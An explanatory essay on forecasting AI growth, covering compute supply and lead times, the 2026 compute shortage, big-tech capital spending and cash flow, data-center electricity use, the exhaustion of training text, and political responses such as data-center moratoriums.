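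That 2.5-fold rate is down from about sixfold in 2023, when, as Epoch AI explains, the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 coincided with the arrival of Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, which had not yet appeared in its sales figures in July. Other suppliers are also responding to demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Similarly, high oil prices in the 1970s brought in producers from outside OPEC.

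### Longer waits for larger projects

Larger purchases of compute take longer. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho estimated the lead time, the delay between planning a project and using it, at each level of a developer's investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
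| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

They infer from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They argue that investors won't commit a thousand times more money at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will instead fund one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer lead times slow growth.

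When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, they expect it in about 2035.

A five-year delay looks too large at first, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps and so should add less than two years. The delays have to compound. Suppose that investors multiply compute by the same factor in each lead time, and that the lead time starts at $L_0$ and grows by $k$ years per tenfold increase. If the trend without delays gains $r$ orders of magnitude a year, the time needed to gain $X$ of them is

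$$T = \frac{1}{r}\left(X + \frac{kX^2}{2L_0}\right)$$

Here $r = \log_{10} 2.2 = 0.34$ and $X = \log_{10}(1000/15) = 1.82$. With no growth in lead times, $T$ is 5.3 years. With $k = 1$ and a starting lead time of one year, it is 10.2 years, which matches their date of 2035. But their table suggests a lead time of at least two years at $15 billion, and starting from two years cuts the delay from 4.9 years to about two and a half.

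Edelman and Ho also concede that $k$ could be as low as four months, which would make the delay about a year and a half even with the shorter starting lead time. They still expect a slowdown, but they list other ways they might be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash program. With better tests of a model's economic value, investors might not have to wait for a product. Robots might also speed up construction, though Edelman and Ho regard this as speculative.

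The slowdown that Edelman and Ho expected had not arrived a year later. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, faster than the earlier trend. Investors also committed money before seeing returns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the program, and lenders had agreed to much of it before revenue rose sharply.

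The rule may still prove correct at larger sizes. In the table, someone has to build a new chip factory once spending reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and leading developers are only now committing that much. Chipmakers are wary of building factories based only on a customer's promise to buy. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, says that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, can't afford a factory that runs below about 80% of capacity. TSMC nevertheless planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Makers of gas turbines are also cautious, after a decade of flat sales.

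### The compute shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published two months later, compared the supply of compute for running models with the demand for it.

For supply, Epoch AI calculated that the world's most advanced Nvidia chips could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and checked the calculation against real tests. The low figure is for long requests, such as those of coding agents, because the model has to read back a stored record of all the earlier text for every token it writes. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year.

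It estimated demand by applying the token use of engineers at Apple and staff at Meta to every software engineer who uses AI daily, which gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Google's token count and an estimated total for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year.

If supply starts at $S$ and demand at $D$, demand catches up after

$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln(10/3.4)}$$

years. For long requests, demand would overtake supply within ten months on the low estimate and already had on the high one. For medium-length requests, with a supply of 6 billion tokens a second, the answer is anywhere from under five months to just over three years. So the calculation supports the idea of a shortage but can't date one, and users' complaints were better evidence that it had begun.

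The tenfold figure counts tokens that companies actually served, which can't exceed what the hardware allows. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold, then smaller models, more efficient software and spare capacity must already have covered the remaining factor of about three. Epoch AI makes a similar point about smaller models, and adds that falling prices drove some of the growth. Demand at a constant price would therefore have grown less than tenfold.

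Suppose, though, that a 2.9-fold gap did open each year and that price alone had to close it. If a 1% rise in price cuts use by $\varepsilon$%, the price must rise by a factor of $2.9^{1/\varepsilon}$. That is 2.9-fold when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and more than eightfold when it is 0.5. Chip rents did go up. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha reports a 48% increase in two months for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a 20% increase at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, but gives no source for either figure. A gap that widens 2.9-fold a year widens by about 20% in two months, and a 48% increase could have closed it if developers had passed the cost on to users.

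AI companies mostly did not raise prices in response to the shortage. Heim says they prefer usage limits because limits let everyone keep some access. Ojha adds that they are competing for users and so can't simply pass on the cost. Anthropic made usage limits run down faster at peak hours, lowered a default setting for how Claude reasons, stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and began steering users to a smaller model. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant reached four million a week. Similarly, when price controls kept gasoline cheap in the 1970s, American drivers had to wait in line for it.

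Growth in tokens or users can therefore slow because of rationing even while demand keeps growing. Customers were being turned away when Claude's usage leveled off in April 2026, but the slowdown could have been mistaken for fading interest. Prices and usage limits help to distinguish rationing from weakening demand.

Supply has since adapted to the shortages. According to Epoch AI, world computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Its index of agent capacity also includes memory and the links between chips.

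### Why Anthropic bought too little

The shortage hit Anthropic hardest partly because it had chosen to buy less. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI developers have to pay for capacity before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described this problem in an interview that Ojha quotes. Revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion annualized at the start of 2026. Another two years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But data centers take a year or two to build, so he had to choose in advance how much compute to buy. If he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He chose to buy enough to support hundreds of billions in revenue and accept the risk of turning customers away.

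Inventory theory has a standard formula for this choice, the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If a unit of compute costs $c$ and brings in $v$ when a customer uses it, the most profitable capacity $q$ satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = 1 - \frac{c}{v}$$

When each dollar of compute earns $1.50, the right side is one third, so the developer should buy enough to cover all demand only one time in three. Sensible buying therefore normally leads to shortages. If revenue could land anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, with equal probability along a log scale, the formula gives enough capacity to serve about $215 billion of revenue, close to Amodei's "hundreds of billions". The formula leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which is a reason to buy even less.

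Anthropic's revenue grew about as fast as the trend Amodei had declined to bet on. Annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May and reached $68 billion in the third quarter, and if it grows as quickly in the fourth quarter, it will end the year near $100 billion. At a conference in May, Amodei said that Anthropic could grow 80-fold in the year, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh, in *AI*. Anthropic lost customers because of its caution, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake. A company could go bankrupt betting on a trend that doesn't hold, while a forecaster who gets the same trend wrong loses little, so the company will tend to buy less than its own best guess calls for.

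### When the cash ran out

The largest cloud companies build much of the capacity that AI developers rent. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the finances of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle since the release of GPT-4. Their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, was growing about 23%. On these trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit at a different date changed that estimate by only about three months.

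The forecast was right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion. Their spending had never exceeded their intake in records going back to 2011. Professional analysts' forecasts were less accurate. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in January they expected the five to spend about $485 billion in all of 2026, and by July they had raised this to $730 billion. The same trend lines were less accurate for single companies. They predicted that spending would exceed intake at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the summer of 2027, but both companies were spending more than they took in by the third quarter of 2026.

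Before the crossing, the companies paid for most of the growth themselves, so a fall in their share prices did not stop construction. Now they need outside money. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet raised about $12 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. If the two trends continued from 2026 levels, the shortfall would be about $370 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Investors' doubts are a self-correcting factor that was weak when forecasters measured the trend and gets stronger as the shortfall grows.

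Investors became doubtful that autumn. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after it reported good earnings but negative free cash flow (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, and Nvidia alone lost more than $440 billion in value (Financial Express, *$1 trillion tech wipeout*). By November 25 the index of chip stocks was more than 43% below its June record (CNA, 2026, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*). Anthropic, which had listed at $83 a share a week earlier, was trading below $75.

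Analysts gave several reasons for the sell-off, including new tariffs and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors expected to slow construction. One analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) thought the real problem was higher interest rates, because they undermined confidence in the debt that pays for AI expansion.

Higher rates raise the cost of compute less than one might expect. A gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang in The Information. If a borrower repays $P$ in equal yearly amounts over $n$ years at interest rate $i$, each payment is

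$$A = \frac{P\,i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}$$

The table applies this to $50 billion over five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on one large batch of chips. Lenders charged the first two rates for that batch, and the third is roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in late November.

| Interest rate | Who paid it | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | Anthropic's chip lease, with Broadcom's guarantee | $11.8 billion |
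| 8.5% | The same lease, without the guarantee | $12.7 billion |
| 18% | CoreWeave, by its bonds' market price | $16.0 billion |

Tripling the interest rate raises the yearly payment by only 36%, because the cost of the chips has to be recovered within a few years and makes up most of each payment. A company with fast-growing revenue could afford that. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate.

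In August Epoch AI considered this unlikely in the near term, because investors had lent $4.5 billion against Anthropic's payments without a guarantee. But another $30 billion of the same financing relied on Broadcom's promise to cover losses, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. In late November Broadcom's shares were 41% below their 2026 high, and Alphabet's were about 35% below their midyear level. Both companies are still strong enough to keep their promises, but a downturn in AI would weaken them just when lenders were most likely to need the guarantees.

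Falling share prices would start to affect compute in 2028, because the data centers that will open in 2027 are mostly under construction already. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October Amazon and Google were both still planning to spend considerably more in 2027. Microsoft had cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but it did so because suppliers were delivering capacity late. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauces could put about 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Even if the whole world lost 30% of its additions, growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up the difference in about five months. For a lasting slowdown, investors would have to hold back year after year, which would probably take disappointing revenue as well as one autumn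 of falling share prices.

### Forecasts of computing's electricity use

Electricity is a good test of limits because people have predicted for decades that computers would overwhelm the grid. In 1999, *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, a *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, projected that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade. Mills had estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and all computers together 13%.

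Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate item by item and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Huber and Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, several times the real figure. The laboratory later estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment accounted for about 3% of US electricity use, including the electricity used to manufacture it. So the forecast started from a bad measurement and extended it at a rate that ignored efficiency. By 2010 data centers were using about 2% of US electricity.

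*Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that computing in the world's data centers grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, or about 1% of the world's electricity. Servers had become more efficient, operators were running several jobs on one machine, and companies had moved their work from small server rooms into large data centers that waste less power on cooling. Masanet and colleagues warned that known improvements could offset roughly one more doubling of computing, and not necessarily more.

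Data centers' electricity use then started to climb. The International Energy Agency put it at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, twice the 2018 figure, and Scientific American reports that the agency expects it to double again by 2030. In the United States, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. Someone who assumed flat use after 2018, having concluded from the 1999 episode that alarming electricity forecasts are always wrong, would have been off by a factor of two by 2024.

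Electricity use is the amount of computing divided by the computing done per unit of energy, so its growth factor is

$$g_E = \frac{g_Q}{g_\eta}$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth in computing and $g_\eta$ the growth in efficiency. From 2010 to 2018 computing grew by about 26% a year and efficiency by about 25%, and they nearly cancelled. Epoch AI's figure for the energy efficiency of AI chips since 2010 is almost the same, at 28% a year. What changed is the other number. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the power they need is growing about $2.5/1.28$, or nearly twofold. OpenAI's power capacity grew even faster than that, tripling in 2024 and again in 2025, as Epoch AI reports.

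Efficiency can also increase the amount of computing that people want. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this in 1865, when better steam engines were making Britain burn more coal because so many more businesses could afford to use them. Suppose that a new method lets the same chips do $A$ times as much useful work, such as writing tokens, and that the price of the work falls by the same factor. Demand for the work grows by $A^{\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon$ as before, and each unit needs $1/A$ as much chip time and electricity. Total use therefore changes by a factor of

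$$A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Total use falls if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A method that makes AI models four times cheaper to run would halve total use at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and double it at $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

A chip that only saves electricity has a small effect on the price of computing, because electricity is a small part of the cost. If electricity is a fifth of the cost, a 1% gain in energy efficiency lowers the price by only about 0.2%, and $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 5 before total electricity use rose. Gains like those of 2010 to 2018 therefore tend to save energy, while better algorithms and cheaper chips can raise total use.

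The price elasticity of demand for AI, $\varepsilon$, seems to be above 1 for now. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, and developers' spending on compute has kept rising. Some of that rise comes from models becoming able to do new things, which would have increased demand at any price, so the rise is not a clean measurement of $\varepsilon$. The elasticity should also fall as people run out of profitable new uses, as happened with refrigerators and lighting in rich countries.

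The formula doesn't apply during a shortage. If a data center has customers waiting but can get only one gigawatt, more efficient chips let it serve more customers, but it still uses the full gigawatt. For the next two or three years, the number of power connections under construction is a better guide to AI's electricity use than any estimate of efficiency.

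## Running out of training data

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. People have written a limited amount of text, and the datasets developers use have grown by a constant factor each year. A forecaster can use these two facts to calculate when the text will run out, much as the 1975 film did for oil.

Larger models need more text because of a regularity called a scaling law. The most widely used version, named after a 2022 model called Chinchilla, relates a model's error at predicting text, $L$, to its number of parameters, $N$ (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the number of tokens it trains on, $D$:

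$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little text. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, and for a fixed amount of compute the error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $N = D/20$ gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

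so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text.

### How the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, and that this stock was growing by 4–5% a year. The largest training dataset had 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size every 16 months. They concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

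Their 2024 revision gives a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which accompanied the revision, explains the change. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times as large. They had also found that models can go through the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the usable stock by another two to five. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is about 0.8 English words.)

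Both findings showed that more of the existing text was usable. The first estimate, like the 1972 estimates of oil reserves, had counted only what people could use with the methods of the time. The 2022 paper had listed better ways of separating good text from bad among the developments that could prove it wrong.

### Calculating the crossing date

The 2024 version has datasets starting at about 10 trillion tokens and growing 2.4-fold a year. The time until a dataset of size $D$ reaches a stock of size $S$ is

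$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln(300/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

Counting from the start of 2024, the data would run out at the end of 2027, and slow growth in the stock pushes the date into 2028. Doubling the stock to 600 trillion tokens adds $\ln 2/\ln 2.4$ years, or nine and a half months. The tenfold range in the estimate of the stock moves the date by only 2.6 years.

The oil formula adds up all past use, while this one compares a single dataset with the stock, because training on text doesn't use it up. The oil formula would give almost the same answer, 3.8 years, but running out of text has different consequences from running out of oil. A developer who has trained on all 300 trillion tokens can use them again for the next model, and competitors can use them at the same time, so reaching the limit stops datasets from growing but doesn't make them shrink.

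Developers could then keep making models larger without adding text. In the scaling law, the second term would keep falling while the third stayed fixed. Epoch AI calculates that this could produce gains equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before progress levelled off.

The date also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. They often use more than 20 for a small model, because small models are cheaper to run. Raising the ratio fivefold takes $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much text, which brings the date forward by about a year. Raising it a hundredfold takes ten times as much text and would have exhausted the stock in 2025.

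### Repeating and filtering text

The main evidence for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models. One with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They estimated that $U$ unique tokens, repeated $R$ times after the first pass, are worth

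$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

fresh tokens, with $R^*$ about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen passes 10.5 times, and any number of passes at most 16 times.

Later studies are less encouraging for large models. In the 2023 formula, repetition never does harm, but in practice a model eventually starts to memorise its text, and its error on new text rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this. Its simplest form is $P \cdot R \cdot N/U$, which grows with the number of repeats ($R$) and with the size of the model relative to its text ($N/U$). In the most detailed version, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

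They tested the two formulas by using each to choose a model for the same 500 million tokens of data and the same amount of compute, then training both models. The 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. Their own formula gave one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which predicted text better.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) find in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that $R^*$ falls as models grow. Their formula implies that for a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, all the repeats together are worth only about 0.57 times as much as the original text. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it is right, Epoch AI's allowance for repetition is too generous for the largest models. Cutting the effective stock to a third would bring the crossing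 forward by 15 months.

Further filtering will probably help less than it did between 2022 and 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it helped mainly with noisy datasets, and Villalobos and colleagues describe the gains from selecting data as modest. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code helped as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language.

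### Spending compute to save text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed body of text if compute were unlimited. They cite annual growth of 3% for web text and fourfold growth for compute. They trained on 200 million tokens with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling parameters toward zero. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimate that the two techniques together needed 5.17 times less text than the standard method to reach the same error.

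Running many models at once would be expensive for customers, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in data from an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens.

Some of these gains come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, gained more from repeated text than ordinary models did. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this advantage with the usual weight decay, but it largely disappeared when both kinds of model used strong weight decay. Hiding words still helped ordinary models slightly, by as much as having 1.3 times the text. A leading developer that already tunes weight decay carefully would gain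 less than fivefold from the methods of Kim and colleagues.

The table converts each saving into a delay at 2.4-fold growth, assuming the same saving holds for the largest models. It also includes two ways of rewriting text with another model.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Unique text in the test | Delay in the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words | 1.3-fold | 200–400 million tokens | 4 months |
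| Rephrasing documents | 1.48-fold | 200 million tokens | 5 months |
| Rewriting into long documents | 1.8-fold | 200 million tokens | 8 months |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 5.17-fold | 200 million tokens | 23 months |
| Q Labs' ensemble | 10-fold | 100 million tokens | 32 months |

This is a big assumption, because 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much text as 200 million. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist in larger datasets, but that expectation is also an extrapolation.

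Steady improvement would matter more than any single method. If developers learned to get 1.5 times as much from the same text every year, effective growth would fall from 2.4 times a year to 1.6, and the crossing would take 7.2 years instead of 3.9. Slower growth in demand had a similar effect on the oil forecast. Better algorithms already reduce the compute needed for a given result each year, but nobody knows how much of that saving comes from using less data.

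### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues report that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is four times the researchers' first estimate of all high-quality text.

When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, their text becomes more uniform and less realistic, because each generation loses some of the variety in human writing. Mixing human text back in reduces the problem. Developers also have to keep unwanted machine-written text out of their datasets. The Chinese developer DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of the web data for its V4 models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

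Rewriting human text is safer than generating new text from scratch. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a model rephrased each web document up to 32 times. The benefit levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations that connect them raised this to 1.8 times, with less sign of levelling off. However, the model that did the rewriting was much larger than the one being trained and had seen far more text, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge passed to the smaller model. Qin and colleagues extend results from much smaller models to predict that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion parameters.

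### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a large Chinese model, describes generating many examples of AI agents at work, then training the model through interaction with real and simulated environments.

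Reinforcement learning is probably the most important substitute for text, but no one has published a reliable estimate of how much text it replaces. In the spring of 2025, Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argued that it might mostly bring out abilities a model already had. The post cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Nesov concluded that pretraining might limit what this kind of training could achieve, and expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

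Results since then make a low ceiling unlikely for software. METR's 50% time horizon grew about tenfold between April 2025 and May 2026, while the largest publicly disclosed text datasets barely grew. Better pretrained models may account for part of that growth in time horizon, so it doesn't show how far reinforcement learning can go without them.

### Buying text

Free text is getting harder to collect because more websites are blocking AI companies' crawlers. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) reports that the share of high-quality web text closed to these crawlers rose sharply from below 3%. By 2026, about 79% of large news sites were blocking them, according to *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (Exame, 2026). The supply of usable text can therefore shrink even though the text still exists.

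Exame puts News Corp's licensing agreements at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. Anthropic now spends more than 500 times the Reddit figure on compute each year. Epoch AI argues that if data became the bottleneck, developers would start to spend more on data than on compute, so licensing prices are a useful warning sign of a shortage. These prices don't yet suggest a severe one. Exame also cites unnamed industry reports that data accounts for up to 30% of the cost of training some advanced models.

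Paying people to write general text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Adding that to a stock of 300 trillion tokens would delay the crossing by less than four months. Commissioned writing makes more sense for narrow subjects where a small amount of expert text is valuable.

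Private messages and closed social networks hold a much larger supply. Together with the web, they might contain 3 quadrillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would delay the limit by about a year and a half. But using this data would violate people's privacy, and competing companies control it.

### What had happened by late 2026

The 2022 forecast got the growth of datasets about right. Its supposed total of 9 trillion words is roughly 11 trillion tokens, and Meta passed that in 2024 by training Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Datasets kept growing because developers had learned to use more of the web. In 2026, DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, about three times that total, from public text and data licensed from third parties. DeepSeek describes this data as diverse and high-quality.

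In the meantime, prominent people had announced that the limit had been reached. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human training data and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined disputes this account. Models have continued to improve quickly since then, so the claims were at least a poor guide to the next two years of progress.

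The 2024 forecast is harder to judge because its median date hasn't arrived. Datasets growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens would have reached about 58 trillion by the start of 2026. The largest datasets Nesov lists, from spring 2025, had 36 and 40 trillion, and DeepSeek's newer models used slightly fewer. Growth in disclosed datasets may have stalled because good text is scarce, or because developers found better uses for their compute. The leading American companies don't publish their totals, so the pause may not apply to them.

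Developers have already reached the limit for Chinese text. Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share applied to the 510 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the indexed web, fewer than 7 trillion would be in Chinese, about a fifth of DeepSeek's dataset. Chinese developers also train on other languages, and the shortage of Chinese text didn't stop them from making strong models, although it may leave those models with gaps in their knowledge of China. Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028.

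### The remaining case for a limit

Nesov argues that the shift to sparse models brings the limit closer. A sparse model saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each token, but it needs more text to use its compute best. Nesov cites measurements showing that a model using one eighth of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one using a thirty-second needs about six times as many. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter worked best for a large ordinary model, so the sparser of these two models would need about 240 per active parameter.

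With $r$ tokens per active parameter, the text requirement becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r\,C}{6}}$$

An ordinary model with Grok 4's compute, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At a ratio of 240 it would need about 140 trillion, or three and a half passes through a 40-trillion-token dataset. Nesov thinks training runs of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP are possible in 2028, and at the same ratio these would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes through a 100-trillion-token dataset. By the 2023 formula, those 14 passes would be equivalent to less than 1,000 trillion tokens of new data, and newer studies suggest the true figure is lower.

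DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a recent sparse model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter. This is nearly three times Nesov's ratio, but DeepSeek may have used more text partly to make the model cheaper to run.

The next trillion tokens may also improve a model less than the last trillion did. A commenter on Nesov's post suggested that very large datasets already repeat the same ideas in different words, so a model would learn little from training on them again. Another commenter replied that extra text still helps with rare subjects, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. The scaling laws don't settle this, because they assume additional text is as good as the text already in use.

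Specialised text is scarcer than text in general. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists acute shortages in non-English languages, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine. In mathematics and programming, developers can generate problems and check the answers automatically. A medical judgment or a business strategy may take months to prove right or wrong, and experts may still disagree about it then. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether synthetic data would work in such fields, and their doubt fits METR's November 2026 finding that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. A forecaster has good reason to give the data limit little weight when extending a trend in software tasks, and considerably more when forecasting work whose quality only people can assess.

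## Regulation, public opposition and deliberate slowing

Shortages of chips, power or text slow a trend gradually, because each small rise in cost deters a few more buyers, but political responses come in steps. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that American towns and counties passed 8 new temporary bans on building data centers (moratoriums) in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. Restrictions also spread as governments copy one another. ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future* reports that more than half of Maryland's 24 counties now have a moratorium, and that three governors announced pauses or refusals in one week in September.

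Extending this trend would also be a mistake. The number of new moratoriums grew about 22-fold from June 2025 to June 2026, and another year at that rate would bring 3,700 in June 2027 alone, more than the number of US counties.

Political responses also depend on events that trend lines leave out. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government was reacting to reports that users could bypass the models' safety controls, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order before it was issued. Legislation is much slower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario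 Amodei, called for new rules in September, and eleven weeks later Congress had passed none, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can set off a political response. In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, so people may act on it and make it false. He thought that Marx's prediction of growing poverty had encouraged workers to organize, which slowed the trend Marx had described. Econlib gives the example of warnings of mass starvation, which helped spur research into higher farm yields.

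It can be hard to tell a self-defeating forecast from one that was wrong from the start. In the 1990s many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, by the Commerce Department's estimate, and the new year brought only minor faults. Skeptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on old custom-built programs and could use software that American companies had already paid to fix. Both arguments have some force. Engineers found real faults in important systems, but the experience of countries that started late suggests that some of the money bought very little.

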